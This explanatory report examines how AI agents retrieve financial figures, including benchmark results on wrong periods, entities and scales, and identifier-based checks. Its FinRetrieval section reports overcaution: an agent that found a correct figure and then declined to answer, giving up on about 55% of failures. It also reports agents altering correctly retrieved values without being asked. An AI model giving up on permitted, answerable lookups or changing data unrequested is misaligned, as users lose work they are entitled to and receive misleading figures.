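# Financial data retrieval by AI agents: how figures from annual reports, filings and market statistics go wrong, and how they are checked

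## Financial lookups and the parts of a correct answer

A financial lookup is a request for one financial fact with a definite answer in a source, such as a bank's net interest margin last year, a manufacturer's total assets or the name of a company's finance chief. Analysts, bankers and auditors make such requests many times a day, mostly as small steps in larger jobs. Firms have begun to give this work to AI agents, which are language models that answer by calling tools over several steps, such as a search engine or a database.

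OpenAI and Anthropic both sell AI products for financial work. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that Morgan Stanley and the advisory firm Evercore helped shape. It includes company accounts and earnings transcripts from outside data providers, with citations that link figures to their source tables. *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only institutions OpenAI has cleared can use it. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* presents ten ready-made agents, including one that reads filings and call transcripts and updates an analyst's financial model. Anthropic expects users to review and approve the work before it reaches a client. Both companies advertise pitchbooks and valuation models rather than lookups, but a valuation model starts from looked-up figures, and an error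 in one of them spreads to every cell that depends on it.

### Where the figures come from

Most company figures start in a filing, a document that a company must submit to a regulator. In the US the regulator is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the main filing is the annual Form 10-K. It follows a set order of topics and contains audited financial statements. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify it. The SEC does not vouch for the numbers, as its Office of Investor Education and Advocacy explains in *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*.

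The quarterly Form 10-Q is shorter than the annual Form 10-K, and the SEC's investor page *Form 10-Q* describes its statements as unaudited. Companies file it only for the first three quarters, so anyone who wants fourth-quarter revenue usually has to take it from the company's earnings release or subtract the nine-month figure from the full-year figure. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file a half-yearly Form 10-S instead of the 10-Q, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). Wharton professors were still arguing against the proposal in late November, in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026).

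Filings report annual figures by fiscal year, a period of twelve months, or of 52 or 53 weeks, that need not match the calendar year. Starbucks ends its fiscal year on a Sunday around the end of September, so its fiscal 2020 ended on September 27, 2020. Because 52 weeks is a day or two shorter than a calendar year, the company adds a 53rd week every few years, and Starbucks (2020) told investors that fiscal 2021 would include one.

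The phrase "annual report" can refer to different documents. US companies also send their shareholders an annual report, which may be a glossy brochure with less detail than the 10-K or the 10-K itself. Companies outside the US publish annual reports under their home country's rules, often in another currency and under other accounting standards. Those that also report to the SEC usually use forms other than the 10-K.

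Banks also file reports with their supervisors. A US bank files a quarterly "call report", a standard form with its balance sheet and income, while the holding company that owns it files the 10-K. The two reports cover different legal entities, so their totals differ.

Market data services such as FactSet, S&P Capital IQ and Daloopa copy figures from all these documents into structured databases, which a user or an agent can query by company, line item and period. Many also include share prices and analysts' forecasts. The databases save a great deal of reading but add another set of labels between the question and the original page.

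### Five things that fix a figure

*FinSearchComp* (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions on financial search, includes a question on Starbucks' total assets as of September 27, 2020. It gives the answer as $29,374.5 million. Five things make that the right number.

The first is the reporting entity, the company or group whose accounts the figure describes. Here it is Starbucks Corporation and the subsidiaries it consolidates. The second is the line item, a named row of the accounts, as defined by the accounting rules. The third is the period or date, since revenue is measured over a period and assets on a single day. The fourth is the unit and scale, here US dollars and a multiplier of one million that applies to every figure in the table. The fifth is the version of the source, since a company may publish the same number several times and sometimes revises it.

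Each wrong answer below changes only one of the five parts. The figures come from the accounts in Starbucks' earnings release, *Q4 Comparable Store Sales of -9% in the U.S* (2020), except the 2021 figure, which comes from Stock Analysis on Net, a website that reprints 10-K figures.

| Part changed | Right reading | Wrong reading | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting entity | Whole group | Americas segment only | No total assets printed; for yearly revenue, $16,379.2 million instead of $23,518.0 million |
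| Line item | Total assets | Total current assets | $7,806.4 million |
| Date | September 27, 2020 | September 29, 2019 | $19,219.6 million |
| Date | September 27, 2020 | October 3, 2021 | $31,392.6 million |
| Scale | Millions | Thousands | $29.4 million |
| Version | 10-K (audited) | Earnings release (unaudited) | $29,374.5 million, the same |

Most of these wrong answers look correct. The 2019 figure is one column away from the right one, in the same row, and a reader who does not follow Starbucks has no reason to doubt that it owned $19.2 billion of assets. Only the scale error looks absurd, and only to someone who knows roughly how big the company is. A scale error can also make the figure too large. Stock Analysis on Net prints total assets in thousands, as 29,374,500, and anyone who reads that as millions gets $29.4 trillion, close to the annual output of the US economy.

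The jump between the two years also shows why a line item needs its definition. Total assets rose by about $10.2 billion in a year when Starbucks' sales fell. About four-fifths of the rise came from one row, the right to use leased property, which was $8,134.1 million in 2020 and blank in 2019. A new US accounting rule had put leases such as those on shops onto the balance sheet. Both totals are correct and have the same label, but they do not measure quite the same thing. Starbucks also renamed its "cost of sales" row "product and distribution costs" during fiscal 2020 and noted that the contents had not changed, so a search for the old name can miss the right row.

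A revenue figure has to be given with the length of its period as well as the end date. Starbucks's income statement had one set of columns for the quarter and another for the year, both headed "Sep 27, 2020". Revenue was $6,203.1 million for the quarter and $23,518.0 million for the year. For total assets the date is enough, because a balance sheet describes a single day.

Starbucks published its unaudited accounts in late October 2020 and filed the audited *Form 10-K* (2020) on November 12. Both give the same total, though the audited figure is more reliable. But when a company restates an earlier year, two official documents give different values for the same line and date, so a question that does not name a version strictly has two right answers.

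### How XBRL records the same parts

On a printed page, some of the five parts appear far from the number, in a heading or a footnote. XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) is a format that attaches them to each figure as tags that software can read. The SEC requires it in 10-Ks and 10-Qs, and in recent filings the tags are hidden in the ordinary web page.

The basic unit is a fact. Open Risk Manual's *XBRL Fact* defines it as a value reported against a concept for a given entity, period and unit. For the Starbucks figure the parts are:

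- tag: "Assets", the standard US accounting concept for total assets
- entity: 0000829224, the number by which the SEC identifies Starbucks
- period: the single day September 27, 2020
- unit: US dollars
- value: 29374500000

The value is written out in full, so an agent doesn't have to work out whether it is in thousands or millions. A sample record in the documentation of sec-edgar-api, a programming tool for SEC data, likewise gives a figure for the packaging company Bemis as 465700000. The SEC provides such data free and without registration, according to its *EDGAR Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, so an agent can request "Assets" for Starbucks and receive a list of dated values.

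The five parts of an XBRL fact do not include its version, which is identified by the filing that contains the fact, so software has to track it separately. The format also does not determine which tag matches a question. A fact tagged as total current assets can have the same entity, date and unit as the fact an agent needs, and be just as valid. Companies may also create their own tags when the standard list has no suitable one. XBRL International, the body behind the format, describes a method called anchoring, which links such a custom tag to the nearest standard concept that is wider or narrower in meaning.

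### How an agent finds the answer

Suppose an analyst asks an agent for Starbucks' total assets at the end of fiscal 2020. The question specifies the company, the line item and the fiscal year, but the agent also needs the scale and version of the figure. It also has to work out that Starbucks' fiscal 2020 ended on September 27, not December 31.

Next the agent converts the company's name into an identifier, such as the stock ticker SBUX or the company's SEC number. Then it chooses a tool. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request that names the tool and its inputs, and ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text. Many tools now connect to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to outside software and data, so a data provider can build one connector for many models. S&P Global, for example, runs an MCP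 server that connects its financial datasets to ChatGPT, according to Kensho's *S&P Global delivers trusted financial data and insights to customers through ChatGPT*.

The next steps depend on the source. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) tested agents on a structured database from Daloopa, their employer, and published every tool call. The shortest route took three calls. The first converted a company name or ticker into the database's identifier. The second searched the company's data series, each of which tracks one line item over time, for keywords such as "total assets". The third requested the value of the chosen series for a chosen period. An agent can follow this route without opening the filing, relying on the series name and period label. If the database labels fiscal years differently from the company, the third call can return a real value for the wrong year.

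The other route is to search for the filing, open it and look for the table. A 10-K is long. The main file of Starbucks' 2020 report, for example, is about 4.4 million bytes, much of it tags and formatting. Many systems therefore split documents in advance into pieces called chunks and give the model only the few that best match the question. This works well for a paragraph of prose. A balance sheet is harder to split because the row for total assets is about fifteen rows below the line that gives the scale and dates. A chunk that begins halfway down the table can contain the right number but lack the scale and dates needed to interpret it.

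Once it has a row and a column, the agent extracts the value, converts it if the question calls for another scale or currency, and writes the answer. In Kim and Huang's tests, with models from around the end of 2025, the median time for the whole lookup was between about 10 and 45 seconds for agents with the database.

Each step uses the result of the previous one. An agent that picks the wrong company at the start can still choose the right series, year and scale. Every later call will then succeed, and the final sentence will show no sign of the mistake.

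### Invented figures and misread ones

An agent can invent a plausible figure that no source contains, or it can misread a source and return a real figure that belongs to another company, line, period or unit. Kim and Huang traced the failures of their most accurate agent call by call and found mostly misreadings. The agent had fetched a value for the wrong period or from a related series, such as gross production when the question was about net production. Hu and colleagues describe the same kind of error with share prices, where an agent uses a valid source but returns the opening price instead of the closing price.

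The distinction between the two is not always clear. A model that skips its tools may recall a real figure from its training data, possibly an outdated one, and a reader cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model remembered the number or made it up. A scale error also falls between the two, because it gives the wrong amount using real digits.

Still, the distinction determines which checks work. Suppose a reviewer searches the Starbucks release for the number in an agent's answer. The search would expose an invented $24,816.3 million, because that figure doesn't appear in the release. But it would find the 2019 total of $19,219.6 million in the right table and row, and a citation to that table would be accurate. The reviewer would catch the error only by reading the date at the top of the column.

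## Reaching the right source: web search, filings and databases

An agent can find a company's figure by searching the open web, reading the filing or querying a structured database. Each route returns different material and is prone to different errors.

A web search returns a ranked list of pages, each with a title and a snippet, a line or two of text from the page. Some search tools provide only this list, while others also let the agent open and read the pages, including tables in PDFs. The results mix company releases with news stories and data websites, and the agent has to decide which to trust. *FinNextAssist* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared company reports that eight models wrote with and without search. On the part covering financial statements and ratios, search raised GPT-5's score from 12.8% to 53.9%. GLM 4.6's score rose only from 12.5% to 13.2%, and DeepSeek-v3.2's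 fell from 14.6% to 12.7%. Li and colleagues suspect that unsorted search results can add as much noise as information.

A filing is the company's own record, and an agent that opens the right page gets the figure along with its headings. The agent first has to choose the type of document, such as a 10-K or an earnings transcript, and then find the evidence inside it, as *FinAgentBench* (2025) describes. Systems that search documents in chunks often miss some of the evidence they need. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) split 2,163 SEC documents into 41,726 chunks and ran six searches per question, each returning five chunks. The searches found every necessary chunk for 57% of all questions, but for only 10% of those about an investment manager's three largest holdings. Most *NumTrace* questions concern shareholdings and executives' deferred pay, which are harder to find than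 a balance-sheet total.

Giving a model the whole document avoids the search but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *FinSAgent* (Chi, Tai and colleagues, 2026) gave a model complete 10-Ks and asked it 143 questions from FinanceBench, a public set of analysts' questions about company filings. It got 64 fully right, or 44.8%. Some of FinanceBench's questions ask for a judgement or a calculation, so accuracy on plain lookups may be higher. *FinSAgent* also describes how filings repeat almost the same legal language across companies and years. When a system searches by similarity of meaning, these passages can crowd out the one that matters. *FINSKILLOPS* (Ma, Tai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can mix up periods or companies even when it has relevant evidence.

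A structured database returns a value with its labels. Mansouri, Pilla and colleagues (2026), in *Bypassing Document Ingestion*, built tools that return a whole balance sheet from London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) data when the agent names the company, period and scale. An agent with such tools does not have to interpret a page layout, but it can find only what the vendor has collected, under the vendor's names and period labels.

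### How FinRetrieval compared the web with a database

FinRetrieval, the January 2026 benchmark by Kim and Huang, tests agents on the same 500 questions with and without Daloopa's database. For each question, Kim and Huang picked a company from a pool of 4,649, giving US and non-US companies equal weight. They then picked one of six categories, such as cash flow or company forecasts, and a single data point within it. GPT-5.1 wrote the question from that data point, the neighbouring rows and a screenshot of the source document with the right cell highlighted. Kim and Huang left out values that no person had checked and values that Daloopa had calculated itself, about 9% of the database.

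The questions cover much more than the main lines of the accounts. They include the value of the raw materials and supplies that the German chemicals company Covestro held at the end of 2020 (€537 million) and the number of laser projection systems of a certain type in Imax's new backlog in 2018 (10). About 59% of the questions concern a single quarter.

Kim and Huang tested 14 configurations, which differed in the model, the tools and whether reasoning mode was on. In reasoning mode, a model works through a problem at greater length before it answers. Every agent could search the web and had 120 seconds per question. In eight configurations, the agent could also query the database, ideally by the three-call route described earlier. A model graded the answers.

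| Tools and mode | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web only | 23.0% | not tested | 51.2% | 64.0% |
| Web only, reasoning | 19.8% | not tested | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| Web and database | 88.0% | 81.8% | 80.2% | 86.6% |
| Web and database, reasoning | 90.8% | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.6% |

With reasoning on, the database added 18.4 points for GPT-5.2, 21.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 71.0 for Claude Opus 4.5. With both reasoning and the database, the three leading models scored within 1.6 points of one another, less than the margin of error on 500 questions.

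Accuracy was higher when the second of the three calls, the search for the right series, succeeded at the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 found the series at the first attempt on 87.2% of questions, and its accuracy on those was 92.9%. When the first attempt failed, it made between 4 and 18 further calls and its accuracy dropped to 76.6%. Gemini 3 Pro recovered better, with an accuracy of 91.6% after a successful first search and 85.3% after a failed one. Kim and Huang think that harder questions lead to both more searching and more mistakes, and that the extra calls do not themselves cause the errors.

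The first search succeeded on 95% of cash-flow questions but on only 79% of questions about operating statistics, such as Imax's backlog. Cash-flow lines have fairly standard names, while each company invents its own statistics. Kim and Huang repeated 58 failed searches without restricting the period. In 32 cases the right series still did not appear, because the agent's keywords did not match the vendor's name for it. In the other 26 it did appear, so the period label had caused the failure.

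Every model with access to the database did better in reasoning mode. GPT-5.2 gained 9.0 points and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 2.8. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 searched for a series an average of 1.03 times per question, against 1.78 for Claude. Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's average only to 1.18, so Kim and Huang attribute most of its gain to choosing more carefully among the results. Reasoning also increased GPT-5.2's median response time from 9.9 to 31.2 seconds. With web search alone, reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score by 19.6 points and lowered Claude's by 3.2.

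### Why Claude scored 20% on the web

Kim and Huang give two causes for Claude's 71-point gap. The first is the search tool. Each agent used the web search that its own vendor supplied, and Claude's returned only snippets. Claude could not open a web page or a PDF, while the tools from Google and OpenAI could. Daloopa's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Financial Retrieval*, the company's own summary of the study, compares this to having a library's catalogue without its books. (In an appendix Kim and Huang write instead that all the search tools returned only snippets, which contradicts both their main text and the summary.)

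The second cause is that Claude often declined to answer. When asked for the aluminium company Alcoa's forecast of maintenance costs, it found the correct figure, "$10 million", in a snippet, but ran five more searches for confirmation and then concluded that it could not locate the amount. Kim and Huang put Claude's "gave up" rate at 55%, which includes cases where it kept searching until time ran out. The rate was 8% for OpenAI's agent and under 1% for Google's. Daloopa's summary describes the 55% as a share of Claude's failed answers, which would make it about 44% of all questions.

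Kim and Huang attribute 35 points of the gap to this caution and 36 to the tool. The two causes seem harder to separate than that, because an agent that cannot open a page has good reason to doubt a snippet. The scoring also counts a refusal the same as a wrong figure, although a refusal sends the analyst back to the filing and a wrong figure may end up in a spreadsheet.

The 19.8% does not show that Claude cannot read filings, because it had no way to open one. *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a later test, supports this. It gave each of 15 newer models web search, a page reader and Python. Claude Opus 5 met 87.6% of the grading criteria, the highest share of the 15. It is a stronger model than Opus 4.5 and the questions were different, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the page reader. Still, a Claude model ranked first on that measure when it could open the pages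 it found, after an earlier one without that ability had ranked last.

### How agents failed with the database

Kim and Huang individually examined 524 wrong answers from the eight configurations with the database. They attributed 501 to the agents, 22 to faults in Daloopa's data, such as mislabelled series and mistranslated names, and one to a technical failure.

| Type of agent error | Number | Share |
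|---|---|---|
| Wrong period | 213 | 43% |
| Wrong series | 83 | 17% |
| Wrong field | 52 | 10% |
| Wrong sign | 35 | 7% |
| Poor search strategy | 18 | 4% |
| Other | 100 | 20% |

Period errors come largely from the way companies and databases label fiscal years. A wrong series is often closely related to the right one, such as a component instead of the total. "Wrong field" errors include taking the value for one quarter instead of the year-to-date value, and misreading the currency. Sign errors turn a loss into a profit or a cash outflow into an inflow.

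Only 18 of the 501 errors came from the way the agent searched. In most of the other errors with a named cause, the agent reached the database but retrieved the wrong item or misread the right one. Some agents also retrieved correct figures and then made them wrong. In reasoning mode, for example, an agent might retrieve the right half-year value and then spread it over calendar periods without being asked to. Kim and Huang saw this most often with Gemini.

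### Do tools matter more than models?

Kim and Huang conclude that the tools an agent has matter more than three times as much as the choice of model. Daloopa sells the database and has an interest in that result. The claim also depends heavily on Claude's web score. The database added about 20 points for the two agents whose search tools could open pages, a large gain but smaller than the 51-point gap between the best and worst web-only agents with reasoning on.

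The test's design also favours the database. Every question started from a value in Daloopa's collection, and Kim and Huang had already removed the less reliable entries, so the database was certain to contain the answer. An agent searching the web had no such assurance, since a backlog figure from 2018 may survive only in an old presentation. The 90.8% measures how well an agent finds a figure that the vendor is known to hold. FinRetrieval does not measure how often the vendor holds the figure an analyst wants.

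Mansouri and colleagues come closer to measuring how well a database answers questions that were not drawn from it. The researchers, who work at universities and a research institute, tested LSEG's data on FinDER, a set of questions that other researchers had written about company filings. Their system answered 69.7% of the questions about financials correctly. Its best result was 80.4%, on questions with several calculation steps for which it had retrieved relevant data. Part of the gap from FinRetrieval's 90% is probably due to using questions that did not come from the database, but these tasks are also harder than single lookups.

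Primer, another vendor, tried a different approach to FinRetrieval's questions. *From 90% to 100%* (2026) describes a system that works from company documents Primer had collected and processed in advance, and reports 289 correct answers out of 289. Primer left out the other 211 questions because it had not yet processed those companies' documents. The 289 cover only UK, US and EU companies, which excludes the Japanese and Indian ones whose fiscal years caused other agents much of their trouble. Claude Opus 4.5 with Daloopa's database had already scored 93.4% on US companies. Primer also graded the answers itself, and in several cases counted its agent's answer as correct when it differed from the answer key. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that Primer's system is flawless, but better evidence that well-prepared documents can compete with a database.

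The strongest support for Kim and Huang's view comes from Li and colleagues, who have no database to sell, though they did build the system they tested. It collects filings, market data and web pages, converts tables to common names and units, and uses ordinary software for the arithmetic. On 50 public questions about SEC filings, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 56.7% with the benchmark's standard tools to 77.4% inside this system. On a separate test that graded whole company reports, the system scored 48.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46.8% with GPT-4o-mini, a much older and weaker model. The choice of model made little difference because the surrounding software handled so much of the task.

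With simpler tools, the choice of model makes a large difference. All 15 models in Wang and colleagues' test had the same search, page reader and Python. They met every criterion on between 37.4% (MiniMax-M3) and 71.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) of questions. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) found an even wider range among ten small open models that extracted figures from SEC filings. In the same basic setup, between 17.1% and 82.7% of answers were correct and came with checkable evidence, depending on the model.

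Newer models have also narrowed the gap that FinRetrieval measured between the web and the database. One group of criteria in Wang and colleagues' scoring covers whether the agent found the required facts for the right company, period and unit, which is close to a lookup. Using only public web sources, Claude Opus 5 earned 89.0% of these points and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 86.9%. FinRetrieval's web agents had scored about 70% some eight months earlier. The questions differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they make it doubtful that a current agent without a database would still be 20 points behind.

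Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, updated on November 19, 2026, covers the core research tasks of a financial analyst, which go beyond looking up figures. The top nine models score within three points of each other, led by Claude Fable 5.2 at 69.5%. Inkling 2 Small, one of the nine, scores 67.5% and costs $0.18 per test, while Claude Fable 5.2 costs $4.83. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models for general use but scores only 60.8%, so a general ranking is a poor guide to how well a model does this work.

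This evidence supports a narrower claim than Daloopa's. An agent that cannot open its sources will do badly with any model, and well-built tools can make a modest model perform almost as well as a strong one. When access and tools fall between those extremes, the choice of model still matters a good deal.

### When to use a database and when to read the document

For a standard figure from a large company's accounts, a database saves the agent from having to find and interpret a table. Mansouri and colleagues add that firms often build elaborate systems to extract numbers from documents when a vendor has already collected and checked the same numbers.

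In the same study, Mansouri and colleagues found that this approach retrieved much less relevant data for questions that weren't about financials. The average relevance score was 20.5% for those questions, compared with 72.5% for questions about financials. A table of figures cannot explain why a margin fell or what a contract allows, so the agent has to read the document to answer questions like these.

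Figures in a database can also differ from those in the original filing. *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures* (2026) reports that even values extracted from XBRL tags can differ from the underlying disclosure, partly because of custom tags and differences in mapping. In FinRetrieval, data faults explain 22 wrong answers out of 4,000, or about one in 180. The true rate may be higher, because the answer key came from the same database. If Daloopa misread a filing, the key could contain the same mistake, and an agent that repeated it would be marked correct.

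An agent that reads filings directly avoids relying on a vendor's labels, but it can still reach the wrong source. Zhu and colleagues asked an agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash about Microsoft's debt at the end of fiscal 2026. It took the current portion of long-term debt, $7,832 million, from the first-quarter 10-Q, which was nine months too old. The year-end figure was $9,227 million. Across the three agents in the study, between 67.5% and 81.8% of failing claims had a similar error, in which the digits and arithmetic matched the source but the figure did not mean what the claim said it did.

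Mansouri and colleagues suggest sending questions about quantities to the database and questions about text to a system that reads documents. A single lookup can use both. Daloopa links its data points to the documents they came from, so an agent or a reviewer can take the figure from the database and open the filing to read the heading above it.

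## Picking the wrong company or the wrong officer

An agent usually turns a company's name into an identifier by dropping punctuation and endings such as "Inc." and comparing the rest with a list of known companies, and it has to choose one if several match.

Agents seem to be good at picking the right company when the question gives its full name and the database includes it. Kim and Huang's breakdown of wrong answers in FinRetrieval has no category for the wrong company, so such errors were either rare or among the 100 in the "other" group. Real users are often less precise and may type a ticker, an old name, a brand, or a name that a parent company shares with its subsidiaries.

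### How a name leads to the wrong company

Small differences in wording can make a search fail. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Amin, 2026) compared three systems that answered questions from a year of SEC filings. The database shortened company names, storing the power company AEP Texas Inc. as "aep texas", for example. This put one system, which looked for exact matches, at a disadvantage until Amin told the model how the database shortened names.

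A ticker identifies a security only on one market and at one time. For example, SUI is the New York Stock Exchange ticker for Sun Communities, a property company, but it is also the symbol of a crypto token. QVeris' *Why Do Top Global Models Still Score Below 58% on Financial Analysis?* (2026), a blog post from a vendor of tools for financial agents, reports that a search for "SUI historical data July 2025" easily led to the token, and that adding the exchange and the company's name led to the right filing. QVeris tried only two questions, so the post doesn't show how common the error is.

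Exchanges also reuse tickers. An exchange-traded fund used the ticker META until early 2022, and Facebook's owner, Meta Platforms, began using it that June. An agent that looks up META for 2021 may retrieve the fund's data instead of the company's.

Mergers can attach an old name to a different company. Chemical Bank took the Chase name after a merger in 1996 and is the same legal entity as today's JPMorgan Chase Bank. Visbanking's *JPMorgan Chase Bank, National Association* (2026), a page on a bank data website, still has "chemical-bank" in its address, next to 852218, the Federal Reserve's number for the bank. An agent that follows this number back to the early 1990s will find figures for Chemical, not for the bank then called Chase Manhattan, which had a different number.

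A single filing can also cover several companies. US utilities often submit one 10-K for a parent and the local power companies it owns, each of which has its own duty to report to the SEC. American Electric Power's 10-K, for example, also covers AEP Texas and several sister companies, with a balance sheet for each that has much the same row names and the same dates. An agent can open the right document, find the row for total assets and still copy another company's figure. In XBRL, an extra label shows which legal entity a fact belongs to, but software that ignores it can mix the companies up.

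### Two correct totals for JPMorgan Chase

JPMorganChase, a publicly traded holding company, reported total assets of $4,424,900 million at December 31, 2025 in its 10-K. Its main bank, JPMorgan Chase Bank, National Association, had total assets of $3,752,662 million on the same day. That figure comes from the bank's call report, as reprinted in the *Quarterly Derivatives Report* of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. JPMorgan Chase Bank's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) give the same total.

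Both figures are right, but an investor valuing the shares needs the group's total, while a company deciding whether to leave cash on deposit needs the bank's, because the bank will owe it the money. The two totals differ by $672 billion. Trading assets and borrowed securities account for about $544 billion of the difference, because group companies outside the bank hold a large part of them.

A subsidiary can report a larger figure than its parent, so comparing their sizes is not a reliable check. Here the bank had smaller total assets than the group, but it reported deposits of $2,697,842 million, about $139 billion more than the group's $2,559,320 million. This is probably because other group companies keep money at the bank. The bank counts that money as deposits, but it cancels out when the group combines its accounts.

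The OCC's tables give the same pair of totals for other large groups, all at December 31, 2025.

| Group | Holding company | Main bank | Bank's total as a percentage of the group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | $4,424,900 million | $3,752,662 million | 84.8% |
| Bank of America | $3,411,738 million | $2,636,823 million | 77.3% |
| Citigroup | $2,657,202 million | $1,836,436 million | 69.1% |
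| Goldman Sachs | $1,809,320 million | $644,997 million | 35.6% |
| State Street | $366,047 million | $360,681 million | 98.5% |

Someone who knows the industry would probably notice the Goldman Sachs error, which leaves out almost two-thirds of the group. The State Street totals are only 1.5% apart, so a reader could easily mistake the difference for a later revision.

A search for "JPMorgan Chase total assets" can turn up the figure for the whole group or for its bank subsidiary. The company has announced both sets of accounts in a single notice, *JPMC&Co. 10-K (2025); JPMCB consol fin sts*. Another subsidiary, JPMorgan Chase Financial Company, has its own accounts for the same date, titled *Financial Statements*. The consumer finance site Bankrate gave "JPMorgan Chase" $2.88 trillion in assets in June 2026 because it counted only domestic assets. If the question does not specify the entity,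 it is usually safest to assume the publicly listed group, but the answer should name the entity it describes.

### What identifiers settle

The SEC identifies each filer by a Central Index Key (CIK), which stays the same when a company changes its name. Directors and senior officers who report their dealings in the company's shares also have CIKs. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for legal entities worldwide, including many that never file with the SEC. JPMorgan Chase Bank's *Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income* (2026), its call report for June, gives the bank's LEI as 7H6GLXDRUGQFU57RNE97, along with separate numbers from three US regulators. An agent that requests total assets with any of the bank's codes should not receive the parent company's figure.

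The agent still has to decide which entity the user meant before it can use an identifier, since "JPMorgan Chase" could mean the holding company or the bank. Even with the right SEC company identifier (CIK), it can find two totals for assets, because a bank holding company's 10-K also includes condensed accounts for the parent alone. Those accounts count the parent's stakes in its subsidiaries rather than the loans and securities the subsidiaries own.

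Reorganisations can split a company's history between two CIKs. In October 2015 Google became a subsidiary of a new company, Alphabet, which received its own CIK. An agent that searches under Alphabet's CIK for the 2014 10-K will not find it, because Google filed that report under Google's CIK.

Identifier coverage is also uneven. On the official call report form from the FFIEC (2026), a council of US bank supervisors, a bank provides an LEI only if it already has one. Companies list their subsidiaries in Exhibit 21, an attachment to the 10-K, but the list contains no CIKs. Amin therefore had to match subsidiaries to SEC filers by name, and linked only 246 of 200,869. A low number is expected because most subsidiaries never file with the SEC, but without identifiers it is hard to tell how many links are missing.

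### Owners whose names give no clue

Sometimes the user names a subsidiary, and the agent has to find the parent whose accounts include it. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, tested how far names alone can reveal such links. The benchmark, CORPFAM, uses 6,638,350 US federal contract records from fiscal 2025. Its correct answers are the ultimate parents that suppliers reported when they registered with the government. Of the suppliers that reported a parent, 86.3% had entered themselves, and Gupta removed those entries.

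CORPFAM contains 13,716 true subsidiary-parent pairs and 41,148 false ones. Gupta sorted the pairs by how much the two names have in common. "Distinctive" words exclude common ones such as "Holdings" or "Services". The table shows the share of true pairs that each of two methods found. One compares runs of three letters in the names, and the other uses a small language model to compare the names by meaning. The last column shows how many of the links Gupta could confirm in the parents' Exhibit 21 lists.

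| Names of subsidiary and parent | Share of true pairs | Found by letters | Found by meaning | Confirmed in Exhibit 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical after tidying | 55.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.9% |
| Share a distinctive word | 21.5% | 49.9% | 64.3% | 90.0% |
| Share no distinctive word | 23.5% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 64.2% |

A subsidiary's name may not reveal its parent. Blue Aerospace LLC, for example, belongs to HEICO Corp. Such pairs are common because acquired companies often keep their names. Addresses helped little in matching subsidiaries to parents, because only 5.9% of the parents had received a contract themselves and the data had no address for the rest.

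Most true pairs with no distinctive word in common never reach the matching step, so better matching would not solve the problem. The full list of 114,230 companies produces about 6.5 billion possible pairs, so a practical system first draws up a shortlist. Gupta tried seven ways of shortlisting, including one based on addresses and one based on meaning. Together they shortlisted 76.2% of all true pairs but only 6.8% of those with no distinctive word in common.

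Among unrelated pairs that shared a distinctive word, the letter method also wrongly linked 4.6% and the meaning method 6.5%. An agent that relies on similar names can therefore miss a real subsidiary or mistake an unrelated company for one.

To show that the hidden links are real, Gupta checked 1,575 links against Exhibit 21 in 160 filings and confirmed 77.7% of them. To measure chance matches, Gupta also checked the links that share no distinctive word against the wrong company's list, and confirmed 0.16%. Checking them against a different document from the right company's 10-K confirmed 0.41%. A stricter test used a wrong company with a list of similar length and confirmed 5.79%, still far below the 64.2% confirmed against the right company's list.

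The links that Gupta could not confirm may still be right, because companies can leave minor subsidiaries out of Exhibit 21. But some of the registration data is clearly unreliable. It listed a moving company as the parent of 103 waste-management businesses, and Gupta removed eight such families by hand. For 248 suppliers, Gupta could compare the parents named in two official sources, and they differed substantively in 18.5% of cases. The main result holds despite these faults. If the checked sample is typical, the best method would have found only about 7% of the real links between companies whose names share no distinctive word, even if every unconfirmed link were false.

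Gupta did not test AI agents, so 4.7% is not an estimate of how often an agent finds the right parent company. A language model may have learned in training that HEICO owns Blue Aerospace, or it may look this up. Because companies buy and sell subsidiaries, an ownership filing from the right period is better evidence than a similar name or what the model learned in training.

### People who share a surname

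Amin tested three systems on 20 questions about companies and people, asking each question three times. The data covered 167,050 filings from 10,511 companies, and all three systems ran the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. One system wrote database queries. Another retrieved the eight chunks of text most similar to the question. The third used a graph that links companies, people and filings through identifiers, and it identified the company or person before reading any text. The graph system answered 16 questions correctly on all three attempts, the database system 10 and the similarity search 3.

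The similarity search had trouble limiting its results to one company. For a question about the supply-chain risks Moderna had disclosed, it retrieved supply-chain passages from five other companies, including NVIDIA. The question had worked when the collection held one month of filings, but a full year of filings contained many more passages on the same subject. Amin thinks filtering the passages by CIK would very likely fix this. The system made no false statements in the test. When it failed, it mostly declined to answer or cited no filing.

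The database system made six false statements, and in each it merged different people with the same surname. When asked for every company where Monica Lozano is an officer or director, it included Mondelez and Ternium, whose insiders are Mariano Lozano and Santiago Lozano. On the five questions of this type, the database system passed none of its 15 attempts and the graph system passed 14. The graph system first found the person's CIK, which kept the other Lozanos out of the results.

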